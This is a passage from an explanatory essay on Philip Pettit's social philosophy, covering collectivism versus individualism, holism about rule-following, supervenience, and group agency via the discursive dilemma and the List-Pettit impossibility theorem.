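Chance alone makes large numbers steady. Suppose that people in a country post ten million letters a year, and that the sender of each has a one in ten thousand chance of forgetting to write the address. An average of 1,000 letters a year will lack an address, and if people forget independently of one another, the number will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in nineteen years out of twenty. The steady suicide rates that Durkheim described depend on sadder and more complicated causes, but if those causes change slowly, we should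 expect the rates to change slowly too.

Fay's town is different. If burglaries there happened independently at an average rate of twelve a year, there would be exactly twelve in only about one year in nine, and the chance of exactly twelve for ten years running would be less than one in two billion. Such a run would be strong evidence that something was holding the number at twelve. We would first suspect a gang with a quota, or a police clerk who invents the figures. But if we had ruled these out, and otherwise law-abiding people kept committing burglaries in late December when the total was short, we would have reason to take collectivism seriously. Pettit's argument is therefore empirical. It is strong because nobody has found a town like this, and new evidence could in principle overturn it.

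The remaining argument is that accepting collectivism would make it very hard to live with other people. We treat one another as people who can be reasoned with. If Bob tells Ann that he is thinking of robbing the house next door, she can point out that he might go to prison, or that the owner is a widow, and she expects this to influence his decision. If social forces override people's reasons, Ann's remarks are pointless, and any resentment she feels when he ignores them is misplaced.

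An unwelcome view can still be true, as it was when people found it hard to accept that the Earth moves. But part of what makes the view unwelcome here is also evidence against it. We persuade, warn and make promises to one another every day, and much of it works. A friend who says she will be at the station at six is usually there at six, and the simplest explanation is that she remembers the promise and means to keep it. Anyone who rejects this understanding of people has to explain why it predicts their behaviour so well.

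The argument from cost is much weaker against outflanking. In a town where a law outflanks psychology, Ann can talk Bob out of the burglary, though someone else will commit it instead. That is discouraging, but the same is true in the mill town, where no individualist feels threatened. To reject outflanking, Pettit has to rely mainly on parsimony and the lack of data.

### Did holists ever believe this?

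Even if all of this is right, it may refute few actual holists. Few have said that society controls people regardless of their own reasons, and it is not certain that even Durkheim did. The philosopher John Greenwood thinks that, despite his rhetoric, Durkheim was not committed to making sociology independent of psychology. Holists in recent decades have mostly argued about explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most extreme position in that debate is that social scientists should offer only holist explanations. Even someone who believed that could accept that voters and depositors act for reasons, but see no need to mention those reasons.

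Little makes a related complaint in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023), which discusses an earlier treatment of the distinction by Jackson and Pettit. He thinks they conflate the freedom of individuals with the question of which level of explanation comes first, and that only the latter matters much to sociologists. His example is Southwest Airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights in December 2022. Its scheduling software had been inadequate for years, but its executives were under pressure to report good quarterly results, and the company had put off the expense of replacing it. Little regards this as a case of an organisation's own features causing a disaster. But everyone involved behaved intelligibly, since an executive who postpones a costly upgrade until after the next results has a reason, even if it is a bad one.

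Pettit concedes some of this. In his encyclopedia entry, he distinguishes *hard* collectivism, on which social laws and forces undermine the image of human beings as autonomous agents, from a *soft* kind, on which human agency is merely less central than common sense suggests. An individualist can accept the soft kind. Jackson and Pettit had already granted, in a passage quoted in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, that events would often have turned out much the same without the particular people involved, and that social scientists often do better to start with large-scale patterns than with individuals. They called these claims the "true and attractive core of collectivism".

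Pettit's individualism therefore rules out little that present-day sociologists believe. The distinction is still useful because people infer hard collectivism from soft. Someone who learns that a riot would have broken out whoever threw the first stone may conclude that the man who threw it couldn't help himself. Pettit's distinction shows why this doesn't follow. The riot may have been inevitable because hundreds of angry people were in the square, any one of whom might have decided to throw a stone.

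### Acting on someone else's desire

Paprzycka thinks that Pettit has overlooked a threat to his picture that comes from other people, rather than from neurons below or social laws above. Suppose you are reading on a park bench and someone asks you to move along a little. You move, hardly looking up from your book. You moved because they asked, but it is not obvious that you also *wanted* to do as they asked. John, by contrast, lends his boss his car because he hopes to win the boss's favour, so he has a desire of his own that explains why he does what the boss wants.

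An individualist will say that the bench case must also involve a desire like John's, even if it is less noticeable. Paprzycka proposes that sometimes there is no such desire, and that it is normal for people to act sometimes on their own desires and sometimes directly on the desires of others. She aims only to show that this view is coherent, so that Pettit can't simply assume the individualist account of ordinary action.

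The most natural argument against Paprzycka is that if you hadn't wanted to move, you would have stayed put, so since you moved, you must have wanted to. She replies that "you didn't want to move" can mean two things. It can mean that you wanted *not* to move, perhaps because the stranger looked unpleasant, and then you might well have stayed. Or it can mean that you had no desire either way, which gives no reason to think you would have refused. The argument seems plausible because we read the phrase the first way, but it shows that you wanted to move only if the same claim holds on the second reading. She points out that when people explain why they did a small favour, they often say "I didn't mind", which means that they had no desire not to help, rather than that they wanted to help.

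Pettit and Michael Smith have suggested that a desire can be at work in the background of an action without the agent attending to it. Paprzycka asks why we should suppose that such a desire exists. A bus passenger who doesn't care where she stands will move when someone asks, and if we insist that she had a background desire to move, we seem to deny that she was indifferent. An individualist could answer that she is indifferent about where she stands but not about being polite, since she would probably be embarrassed to find that she had ignored the request.

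Some cases are more troubling than moving along a bench. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, ordinary people obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were lethal electric shocks, although they were convinced that hurting people was wrong. (The shocks were fake.) The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that people tend to keep to an interaction's social framework even when this frustrates their desires. Pettit accepts such findings but says that we act on our beliefs and desires only in favourable conditions, and these studies describe unfavourable ones. Paprzycka objects that this may be reasonable for Milgram's laboratory but hardly fits Goffman, who was writing about everyday life. If ordinary conversation counts as unfavourable conditions, it is hard to see what could count against Pettit's view.

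That is a serious criticism of how Pettit protects his account of psychology from counterexamples, but it doesn't establish collectivism. The stranger at the bench is another individual who wants to sit down, not a social law. You understood the request, and if you had been keeping the seat for a friend, you would have said so. You were open to reasons even if no desire prompted you to move. In Milgram's laboratory, people did obey the experimenter against their convictions, but an order from one person to another is not a force of a special social kind.

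Paprzycka recognises the gap and suggests a way to bridge it. Suppose that only people with a strong desire for power keep high office, so we expect the rest to lose their positions fairly soon. If people also act directly on what others expect of them, some who care little for power will go on behaving as rulers because everyone around them expects it, and there will be less turnover than the individualist predicts. Researchers could test this. Even if it were true, though, the low turnover would follow from how people respond to one another's expectations. The individualist would have to revise her psychological theory, but the social law would still supervene on the revised psychology.

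## What separates atomism from holism for Pettit?

Atomists and holists, in Pettit's sense, disagree about whether a person could think if she had never had anything to do with anyone else. Pettit calls this question *horizontal* because it concerns people's relations to one another, not whether social forces override their reasons. Atomists say that such a person could think, at least in principle. Holists say that the capacity to think depends on interaction with other people, and that this dependence is not just causal. Jackson and Pettit drew the distinction in a 1992 essay. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* summarises atomism as the view that a person's beliefs and rationality are fundamentally independent of the other people in her groups.

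In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit is surprised that anyone likes the atomist picture, on which people are "mental loners" who become competent thinkers on their own and then reach out to other minds. He suggests that growing up in a densely social part of rural Ireland may have drawn him to holism, but his argument for it is about what it takes to follow a rule.

### What the claim says

In "Defining and Defending Social Holism" (1998), Pettit looked for a version of the claim that people need one another in order to think which is neither obvious nor absurd.

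Holism about being a sister or a tenant is trivial, because nobody can be either without other people, and holism about having a pulse is absurd. Pettit centres the dispute on the capacity to think, by which he means more than having beliefs. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, he accepts that a pigeon trained to peck at triangular doors believes that a particular door is triangular, because it acts as that belief would lead it to act. A pigeon raised alone would therefore refute holism about mere belief. But the pigeon doesn't ask itself whether the door is triangular and try to get the answer right, as a person can.

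The dependence also has to be non-causal, since everyone agrees that babies die without carers and that children learn to talk from people who already can. Pettit explains the distinction by comparing vaccination with antibodies. A vaccination causes immunity, which follows some time after the injection, whereas having the antibodies is what immunity consists in. Someone who acquired the same antibodies without an injection would be just as immune. An atomist thinks that other people are like the vaccination, a means of acquiring an ability that one might have acquired otherwise, while a holist thinks that interaction with them is like the antibodies.

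Pettit says "interaction" because the mere existence of other people could hardly matter so much. Suppose a plague kills everyone except one hermit. If thinking depended on other people existing, he would lose the capacity to think when the last stranger died on another continent. And if thinking required only that other people had existed at some time, the claim would be trivial, since everyone has parents.

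Finally, Pettit claims only that holism is true in the actual world. One coherent story about a solitary thinker would refute the stronger claim that such a thinker is logically impossible, and we can easily imagine a god creating a single adult who wonders where she is. Pettit compares holism with physicalism, which many philosophers believe is true of our world while admitting that there could have been ghosts. But he has to claim more than that everyone who has ever thought has had company. That is true because babies can't feed themselves, and an atomist can accept it. Holism is a claim about what the capacity to think consists in for people as they actually are. Similarly, immunity can also work through cells that kill infected cells, but a person who relies on antibodies is immune in virtue of having them.

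### Following a rule without a definition

Pettit's argument starts from a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised in the *Philosophical Investigations* and Saul Kripke developed in a 1982 commentary. To think about whether a shape is regular, a person has to try to apply the idea of regularity correctly, which Pettit calls following a rule. She consciously tries to track a property, knows that she may fail, and expects more care to improve her chances. Usually she relies on habit, but she is ready to stop and think when something seems wrong, as when she bites into a "tomato" and it tastes spicy.

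Suppose Nora, who is six, learns the word "regular" from her father. He shows her a square, an equilateral triangle and a hexagon with equal sides and angles. A geometer could define the word for her, but she would then need to know what "side", "angle" and "equal" mean. Since definitions have to stop somewhere, everyone must be able to follow some rules without one, and for Nora the rule for using "regular" is one of these.

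However, her father's three examples fit many rules, which give different answers about new shapes.

| Rule that fits all three examples | Is a slanted rhombus regular? | Is a long rectangle regular? |
|---|---|---|
| All the sides and all the angles are equal | No | No |
| All the sides are equal | Yes | No |
| The shape folds in half so that the halves match | Yes | Yes |

More examples would exclude some of these rules but always leave others. Kripke made the point with arithmetic. Suppose that someone who has never added 57 and 68 works out that the answer is 125. All her previous sums also fit a strange rule that matches addition except that it gives 5 for 57 and 68. She can't exclude the strange rule by recalling what she told herself when she learned to add, because she could have understood those words in a strange way too. Nora's father has the same difficulty if he tells her to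 "go on in the same way".

### A game that nobody can lose

In practice, Nora doesn't hesitate between the rules. After a few examples, she finds herself calling some new shapes regular and not others, much as the pigeon pecks at only some new doors. Pettit calls this *sensitization*. Many classes of shapes fit the examples, and her disposition picks out one of them.

But if that were all, the regular shapes would just be the ones Nora was disposed to call regular. Suppose she calls a stretched hexagon regular. Her disposition makes it regular, so she is right, and she would have been equally right if she had been disposed to say the opposite. Pettit describes this as a game the players "cannot lose". Nora can't be trying to get the answer right if nothing would count as getting it wrong, so she isn't yet following a rule.

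In his recent work Pettit argues that acting together gives people part of what they need. If Nora and her brother Omar are looking for regular tiles to finish a mosaic, they have to think about the *kind* of tile they want, and each has to expect the other to have the same kind in mind. The pigeon, by contrast, only has to respond to the door in front of it. Pettit draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that children between one and three already commit to joint goals, such as building a tower of blocks, in a way that other primates generally don't. But if Nora and Omar disagreed about a tile, they could just give up on the mosaic, and neither has a reason yet to think that one of them has made a mistake.

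### What other people add

According to Pettit, people who disagree in this way usually assume that they are responding to the same property, and look for something that has misled one of them. Suppose Nora says that a tile is regular and Omar says it isn't. They discover that Nora has been looking from the far end of the table, where the angle makes a stretched hexagon look regular. Bad light or poor eyesight might explain other disagreements. If they can't find an explanation, they can ask more people. A child who finds that everyone else disagrees with her will usually suspect that she is the one who is wrong.

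Nora can now make mistakes, because the regular shapes are the ones she would call regular if nothing were hiding the evidence from her or distorting her view of it. Her disposition still picks out the rule, but she learns from disagreement with other people when not to trust it. Pettit thinks that teaching makes this way of handling disagreement almost inevitable, because a teacher and a learner can't carry on unless they assume there is a common pattern to pick up. He compares people who follow a rule with friends who know a route across a mountain park but can't draw or describe it. At each landmark they can usually tell where to go next, and when one of them goes wrong the others are likely to correct her.

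On Pettit's account, the majority can be wrong. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, imagined an orchestra in which a player's note is wrong simply because it clashes with what the others are playing, and pointed out that judgment isn't like this. If everyone else suddenly said that 57 and 68 make 5, a person who still said 125 would be right. Pettit can agree. Nora listens to the others because they are unlikely all to be looking from a bad angle, but a whole generation can be wrong if something affects everyone. He mentions a suggestion that violet began to appear in paintings in the 1860s because people had only recently evolved enough sensitivity to notice it. Some disagreements may never end. People may then set the case aside, suspect that something undiscovered is misleading the other side, or decide that the property has no definite boundary there.

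The philosopher Alex Miller has suggested that an account like this may be circular. Nora seems to need the idea of a shared rule before she can treat Omar as following one, and having that idea looks like a case of the ability Pettit is trying to explain. Pettit replies that Nora only needs to *act* as though there were a shared rule, by balking at disagreements and looking for their causes. A small child can do this without any theory about rules.

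That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the capacity to think consists partly in interaction. Pettit closes *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* by asking, as a challenge, what following a basic rule consists in if not a practice of this kind. An atomist can answer that one person could do the same thing alone.

### Could she correct herself?

Blackburn was arguing against Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, on which calling someone a rule-follower only marks her as a competent member of the community. He observed that the members of a community are related to one another as the momentary stages of a single person's life are. If the problem is that a finite set of answers fits many rules, a community has it too, since its members have given only finitely many answers. Pettit avoids this difficulty because he relies on dispositions to pick out the rule and on other people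 only to make error possible. But Blackburn's comparison suggests that error could also be possible for one person alone. If Nora can discover a mistake because Omar disagrees with her, perhaps she can discover one because she disagrees on Tuesday with what she said on Monday.

Blackburn also thought that dispositions leave more room for error than people suppose. A calculator meant for addition but wired wrongly could be physically identical to one designed to compute some other function. If we know only which answers it gives, we can't say that it is making mistakes. But a person is disposed to *withdraw* answers as well as to give them, so we could say that she is following the rule that fits the answers she would keep after checking.

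He borrowed an example from Michael Dummett in which a man who has been alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it on demand, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. It is natural to say that he is following principles. We can imagine a similar case with shapes. A woman who has always lived alone covers her pots with flat stones, and prefers regular ones because they fit whichever corner points forward. One evening she chooses a stone that looks regular, but in the morning it jams when she turns it. She looks again, sees that one side is too long, and decides not to choose stones at dusk. Like Nora and Omar, she has assumed that both judgments were about the same property and has found out what misled her. Blackburn said of someone who keeps a private record of her sensations in order to predict them that "system soon enforces recognition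 of fallibility".

Pettit considered such a rival in 1998, in a version where one person's responses clash a moment apart. He grants that a solitary individual might notice that her responses vary, identify what is interfering with them and try to track the property that shows up when nothing interferes. But he thinks this is "hardly robustly likely", meaning that it would take good luck, whereas creatures who teach one another could be expected to develop the practice. He adds that the property she tracked might be peculiar to her.

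This large concession is consistent with holism, which is only about how actual people think, but Pettit then needs some reason to believe that actual people don't manage in the solitary way. Nora presumably learns from her own second looks as well as from Omar. If either would be enough on its own, she could think without Omar, so her capacity to think doesn't depend on him.

Pettit could answer that Nora's self-correction is social because she is treating her earlier self as she has learned to treat other people. Pettit (2025) argues along these lines in *When minds converse* that the capacities special to human minds emerge as social skills in conversation, and that people then internalize them. But if a child learns a skill from others and later exercises it alone, the skill seems to depend on other people causally, as immunity depends on a vaccination, rather than constitutively, as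 immunity depends on antibodies.

O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, describes experiments that bear on how people learn to check their judgments. In one, children had to work out where a marble was. When three-year-olds saw two conflicting pieces of evidence one after the other, they went by the more recent one and didn't look for more. They were significantly more likely to check when a partner with conflicting evidence chose a different place. Great apes, by contrast, looked again when their own evidence conflicted but largely ignored a partner who disagreed. O'Madagain concludes that there may be both a social and a non-social route to this kind of judgment.

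The children's behaviour fits Pettit's account of how human beings come to check themselves, and the apes' behaviour suggests that conversation isn't the only way this can happen. But an ape that looks again may be unsure only about where the reward is. It needn't be thinking about a property and wondering whether it has applied that property correctly, so it may not be following a rule in Pettit's sense. The result with children concerns what *prompts* a child to check. An atomist can agree that other people are very effective at prompting this, so the result doesn't favour holism over atomism.

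### Crusoe after the shipwreck

Pettit claims that people depend on interaction with others for the capacity to think, not that they lose it whenever they are alone. He accepts that Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe goes on thinking after the shipwreck. Crusoe, unlike the man with the Rubik's cube, grew up among other people.

The atomist will object that Crusoe's upbringing only caused an ability he now has by himself. A holist can reply that the past is sometimes part of what a thing is, as it is with a dollar bill. When Crusoe wonders whether a shell is regular, he is trying to apply the idea he shared with people in England, and he would take their disagreement as a sign that he had made a mistake.

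This explains quite well which rule Crusoe is following, but not why he needs a social past to follow any rule. Suppose an exact copy of him came into existence on the beach by accident. The copy would sort shells, correct himself and listen to visitors as Crusoe does, with just as much room for error. Pettit can allow that the copy thinks, because holism is only about actual people. But it would then be hard to deny that Crusoe, like his copy, thinks in virtue of what he is now ready to do rather than whom he once met.

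### A brain in a vat

Philosophers imagine a brain in a vat that has never met anyone. A computer keeps it alive and sends it the signals it would receive from eyes and ears, so that it seems to have a body and a family. It seems to the brain that its father once showed it a square and that its brother now disagrees with it about a tile. The brain looks for an explanation of the disagreement and may decide that it made the mistake itself.

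If holism were a claim about every possible world, a brain in a vat that could think would be a counterexample. Pettit can concede that such a brain thinks, because he claims only that people in the actual world, who are not brains in vats, depend on interaction. But in the vat, the mere appearance of other people provides everything that interaction with real people was supposed to provide. An atomist will suspect that the same is true outside the vat, and that Nora needs only to *believe* that others share her rules.

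A holist might answer that Nora depends on Omar even though a convincing illusion of him could have taken his place. Similarly, a traveller who follows a signpost home depends on it, even though a lucky hallucination of one would also have got her there. That seems right, but the traveller's dependence is causal, and atomists don't deny that people depend on one another causally.

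## Are Pettit's two distinctions independent?

Pettit thinks that social forces don't override people's reasons and that people need one another to think. In *The common mind*, he calls this combination "holistic individualism". It makes sense only if the two questions are independent, so that an answer to one leaves the other open. Paprzycka, who disagrees with Pettit about much else, says the questions are independent despite a superficial resemblance.

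We can test whether the two distinctions are independent by trying to describe a society for each of the four combinations. We can imagine a town founded by adults who each grew up alone on an island, fed by a machine. Like the woman who covered her pots with flat stones, each learned to think by noticing that her judgments clashed and working out what had misled her. Nora and Omar's neighbours can think only because they check their judgments against one another's. Either group could live under the ordinary laws of the mill town or under the law of Fay's town, which makes honest people break into houses whenever the year's total is short.

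| Combination | How people are able to think | Why there are burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist atomism | Each islander learned alone | People need money, and the mill has only seven jobs |
| Individualist holism (Pettit's view) | Neighbours check one another's judgments | People need money, and the mill has only seven jobs |
| Collectivist atomism | Each islander learned alone | A social law requires twelve a year |
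| Collectivist holism | Neighbours check one another's judgments | A social law requires twelve a year |

Collectivist atomism is coherent, though it looks like the oddest combination because people whose ability to think doesn't depend on society seem the least likely to be controlled by it. The law in Fay's town requires people who have reasons, since otherwise it would have nothing to override, but it doesn't matter how they came to have them. An islander could climb through a stranger's window in late December while still believing that stealing is wrong.

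Pettit also cannot object that the islanders are impossible. His holism is only about actual people, and in an essay on the British philosopher Peter Winch, Pettit grants that a solitary rule-follower is "logically or abstractly possible".

Philosophers are harder to place in the table than societies, because many addressed only one of the two questions. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* suggests Hobbes and Descartes as atomists, Hobbes for his account of people in the state of nature and Descartes for his method of doubt. That doesn't tell us what either thought about social forces. Malook (2023), in *Muhammad Iqbal, Philip Pettit and the Explanation of Social Ontology*, associates collectivism with Vico, Rousseau, Herder and Hegel, whereas Pettit's 1998 essay listed them as holists. Both could be right, but showing that would take separate evidence.

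Pettit's labels "vertical" and "horizontal" can mislead here. His vertical question is whether people act on the reasons they have, and his horizontal question is what makes them able to have reasons. Paprzycka holds that people sometimes act directly on other people's desires. She thinks evolution would have favoured some conformity, since a newcomer does better to copy what a group has already tested than to risk a way of behaving that might fail. If she is right, relations between individuals bear on the vertical question too, so the direction of an influence does not separate the two questions.

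### Holism and supervenience

Malook describes individualism as the view that people's beliefs and desires depend only on their own brain states, so that society can affect their thoughts only by first affecting their brains. If this were Pettit's individualism, it would be incompatible with holism.

To see why, suppose that Nora can't tell certain red buttons from green ones. Her father taught her the word "green" using a few green buttons, and she now adds a red one to the pile. In World 1, everyone else sees the difference and will soon persuade her not to trust her eyes about such buttons. In World 2, people's eyes have always worked like Nora's, so nobody will ever object. On Pettit's account, she has made a mistake only in World 1, because which rule she is following depends partly on what disagreements she and other people would have and how they would settle them. Yet her brain is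 in the same state in both worlds when she puts the button down. So Nora's own make-up does not fix what she is thinking, and local supervenience fails for thoughts, as it does for political office.

This is clearest for *what* Nora thinks. It is less clear for whether she can think at all, since Pettit can allow that an accidental copy of her, like the copy of Crusoe, would think too.

Worlds 1 and 2 are consistent with global supervenience because they differ in some facts about individuals, namely other people's eyesight and what those people are ready to say.

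A critic might still suspect that combining individualism with holism is circular, since the individualist says that facts about individuals fix the social facts, and the holist adds that individuals can't think without society. But Pettit's holist needs very little society. On the view that Pettit shares with Winch, a rule-follower must have dealings with somebody, but it doesn't matter with whom or of what kind. Omar's frown and his father's correction are events in the lives of individuals, so they can go into the individualistic base along with Nora's thoughts. The combination would be circular if nobody could think without a parliament, since parliaments would then have to go into the base too. Baumann similarly accepts that human beings are irreducibly social animals but holds that facts about them, "socialized as they are", constitute the social facts.

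An atomist doesn't have to accept local supervenience either. If an islander looks at a stream and thinks "that stream is rising", her thought is about the stream in front of her. An exact copy of her beside a different stream would be thinking about that one. Her thought therefore depends on something outside her, but not on other people. So holism requires more than denying that a person's make-up fixes her thoughts.

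### Collectivism and supervenience

A collectivist can accept that facts about individuals fix the social facts at each moment, and deny only that psychology and circumstances fix the *laws*, and so what happens next. Suppose two towns are exactly alike until noon on 28 December, with eleven burglaries each. In one, a social law requires twelve, and that evening Fay breaks into a house. The other has no such law, and she walks home. By the time the totals differ, Fay's behaviour differs too. So the towns never differ in their social facts while matching in the facts about individuals, unless the law itself counts as a social fact.

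A collectivist holist denies both that a person's make-up fixes her thoughts and that psychology and circumstances fix the social laws. Pettit, an individualist holist, denies the first claim and accepts the second. A collectivist atomist denies the second and leaves the first open. Only an individualist atomist can accept both. All four positions are consistent with the global supervenience of social facts on individuals, and with Epstein's view that this supervenience fails because of spoiled milk and broken refrigerators.

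Individualism is therefore the only one of Pettit's two positions that is close to being a claim about supervenience. It implies that social laws supervene on psychological laws in the same circumstances, and adds that people act on their own reasons. Holism has a consequence for local supervenience, but it is a claim about what thinking consists in, whereas supervenience is only a pattern of variation.

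*The micro and the social* argues that supervenience is useless for society anyway. Its example is the price of soybeans in Chicago, which it gives as 1,060.50 on 1 May in both 2023 and 2025, and 1,000.00 on 1 May 2024. The traders and their motives were different each year, even in the two years when the price was the same. Little concludes that the rule "no social difference without an individual difference" is vacuous, because there is always an individual difference.

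He is right that no two actual trading days will ever test the rule. But supervenience also covers merely possible cases, and it can fail in those, as Epstein thinks it does for Starbucks.

Little also imagines two would-be dictators who face populations with the same basic psychology. One meets little resistance, and after ten years much of the country applauds him. The other's supporters turn violent too early, alarmed citizens begin to trust one another, and his hold on power becomes precarious. Little takes this to show that the same kinds of people can make up different regimes, which is true if we describe the people only by their general capacities. By the end, though, the citizens of the two countries differ in what they trust and expect, and the countries have different pasts. The example is a good warning against trying to derive a regime from human nature, but it doesn't support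 collectivism, because everyone in both countries is responding intelligibly to what has happened.

### Where Winch went wrong

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch argued that we can't study people the way physicists study falling bodies. Pettit took to the book eagerly when he was young. When he reread it for his 2000 essay, he still accepted Winch's views on understanding individuals, but not most of his views on understanding societies.

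According to Winch, we understand what someone is doing by seeing which rules they are following, and spotting regularities isn't enough. A person could know how often each word occurs in Chinese without realising that Chinese is a language. People can't have learned all their rules as formulas, because they would need a further formula for applying each one. And someone can follow a rule only if others can point out her mistakes. A sociologist of religion therefore has to learn what believers count as prayer or as sin by joining in their way of life, at least in imagination.

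Pettit thinks these claims are broadly right, though Winch ruled out a solitary rule-follower too quickly. They also lead naturally to holism, but Winch, surprisingly, reached it by another route. He said that people's social relations exist only through their ideas, and that ideas have *internal* relations, which hold because of what the ideas are. For example, nobody could understand "red" without understanding "not yellow". He inferred that social relations are internal too. Pettit replies that one person's ideas could all be connected in this way even if she were the only person around.

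Winch then said that his view conflicted, "of course", with Popper's methodological individualism, because we can't use the actions of individual persons to explain the concepts we need for describing society. Pettit calls this step a non sequitur and considers two things Winch might have meant. If Winch meant concepts that people could have developed in isolation, on his own view there aren't any, and we couldn't use them to explain anything. If he meant that we can't explain society while ignoring people's relations and what they think of one another, Popper would have agreed, since he asked for explanations "in terms of individuals, their attitudes, expectations, relations, etc."

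Once we separate the two questions, we can see that Winch's argument needs another premise, because the fact that people need one another to think doesn't show that anything overrides their thoughts. His step looks natural if we use a single scale from the individual to the social, since the more social our thinking is, the less room there seems to be for individualism.

Winch made a similar leap about sociological laws. The sociologist Georg Simmel observed that hatred between parties or sects is especially fierce when they come from similar backgrounds, because each has to avoid being confused with the other. Winch suggested that in stating such a law we make explicit what is already implicit in how we understand these groups, much as a logician makes explicit how we reason. Pettit finds this extraordinary, since it would mean that philosophers could confirm by reflection that unemployment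 leads to crime. Someone may know exactly what her neighbours mean by prayer, yet have no idea whether fewer of them will be praying in twenty years. In a 1990 preface, Winch admitted to "serious distortions" in his final chapter.

Pettit reads Winch as a collectivist as well as a holist, but the evidence for collectivism is thin. Popper's postulate is about how to explain social phenomena, so rejecting it makes Winch an explanatory holist. Nothing Pettit quotes suggests Winch thought social laws override people's reasons, and that would be an odd belief for someone who explained actions by rules that people understand. Pettit concludes that Winch makes no case for anti-individualism and may have been misled into it.

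### Other disputes

This difficulty in placing Winch supports Little's complaint that Pettit's vertical question conflates people's freedom with the priority of one level of explanation over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most enduring debate about holism in social science is whether researchers can do without explanations that cite social phenomena. Neither of Pettit's distinctions settles this question. Kincaid, for instance, is an explanatory holist, but this doesn't tell us where to put him in the table. The distinctions also leave out Epstein's question about whether individuals are what put the rules for money or presidents in place.

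Little's *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* rejects atomism because societies form people, and rejects collectivism because people still act on their own ideas. That seems to put Little beside Pettit. But he adds that institutions have causal powers of their own, which we don't need to reduce to facts about individuals, and the table has no place for this claim. An atomist could also accept that societies form people, if "form" means only "cause to develop".

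Little doubts, too, that Pettit uses "atomism" in the usual way. An atomist usually thinks we can describe human psychology completely before mentioning society, and then work out what happens when people with that psychology meet. The description might include self-interest, a concern for survival and an ability to weigh risks, but not an impulse to return favours, because that already implies social relationships. Little also finds it unclear what Jackson and Pettit meant in 1992 by asking whether people depend on one another "logically" in order to think.

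Pettit answers the second point in his later work, where he says that the dependence is non-causal and holds only in the actual world. The first point is a fair warning about the word. Traders who learned to think by talking to others might still care only about profit, and a theory of their behaviour could be atomist in the usual sense but not in Pettit's. Conversely, an islander who taught herself to think might meet other people and find that she strongly wants to repay their kindness.

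Pettit's 2014 essay adds a separate question, which is whether groups, as well as the people in them, can be agents. He had already argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups of a certain kind are subjects with intentions of their own. Someone could accept this whatever they thought about the other two questions. The islanders, who learned to think alone, could found a company with goals and procedures, and its members could follow those procedures for their wages, without any social force overriding their reasons. Nora and Omar's neighbours could depend on one another for every thought without forming a group that decides anything. Even the law that makes Fay climb through the window doesn't turn her town into an agent, since the town need not want twelve burglaries or know how many it has had.

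## Can a group hold views that its members do not settle one by one?

**Singularism** is the view that only individual people are agents in their own right. Weber held it, at least for the purposes of sociology. A singularist can still say that a court thinks a contract is invalid, but she means only that most of the judges think so.

Pettit agrees that talk of a group's views is sometimes shorthand for talk of its members' views. If a book club "thinks" a novel is overrated whenever most of its members do, anyone who knows the members' opinions of the novel also knows the club's. He therefore counts a group as an agent in its own right only if its members' attitudes don't mechanically fix the group's, issue by issue. Meeting this condition isn't enough. A club that settled every question by rolling dice would meet it, but would have no stable picture of the world to act on.

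Pettit argues that a group can hold views its members do not settle one by one, even without deciding at random, because groups usually have to decide several connected questions. The majority's answers to these questions can contradict one another even when each member's answers are consistent. If the group only had to decide whether a novel is overrated, the members would presumably just ask one another.

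### Three workers and a safety guard

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electric shocks. They agree that they should buy the guard if and only if the danger is serious (p), the guard would work (q) and they could bear the loss of pay (r).

| | Is the danger serious? (p) | Would the guard work? (q) | Is the loss bearable? (r) | Buy the guard? (p and q and r) |
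|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker has a good reason to vote against the guard, given their beliefs. But if the company adopts the majority's answer to every question, it will hold that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable, yet reject the guard by a unanimous vote. This happens because a different pair of workers accepts each premise, so no worker accepts all three.

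Legal scholars, among them Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, first noticed the problem in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox. In one of their cases, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. The first judge accepts both points, the second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that there was a breach. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also finds him not liable.

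This pattern of opinions is not rare. If each judge were equally likely to accept or reject each point, independently, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of opinions. In 16 of them, majorities accept both points, and in 6 of those 16, most of the judges find the defendant not liable. Real judges hear the same arguments, so their opinions won't be independent, and the true frequency could be higher or lower.

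Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise whenever people reason together about connected questions. Ann, Bob and Cy won't buy the guard if they vote only on whether to buy it, but they will if they vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit argues that the ideal of deliberative democracy, on which groups should decide by reasoned debate, is ambiguous between these two procedures, because both begin with a debate about the premises.

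### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of other procedures has the same problem as majority voting. Their theorem covers only all-or-nothing judgments, not degrees of confidence, such as being 70% sure that the guard would work, or rankings of options, such as preferring a guard to a pay rise.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate statements, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. No procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions.

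| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of members' opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Anonymity | If members swapped their whole sets of opinions with one another, the result would be the same |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement |
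| Completeness | For every statement at issue, the group accepts either the statement or its negation |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a statement and its negation |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every statement at issue that follows from other statements it accepts |

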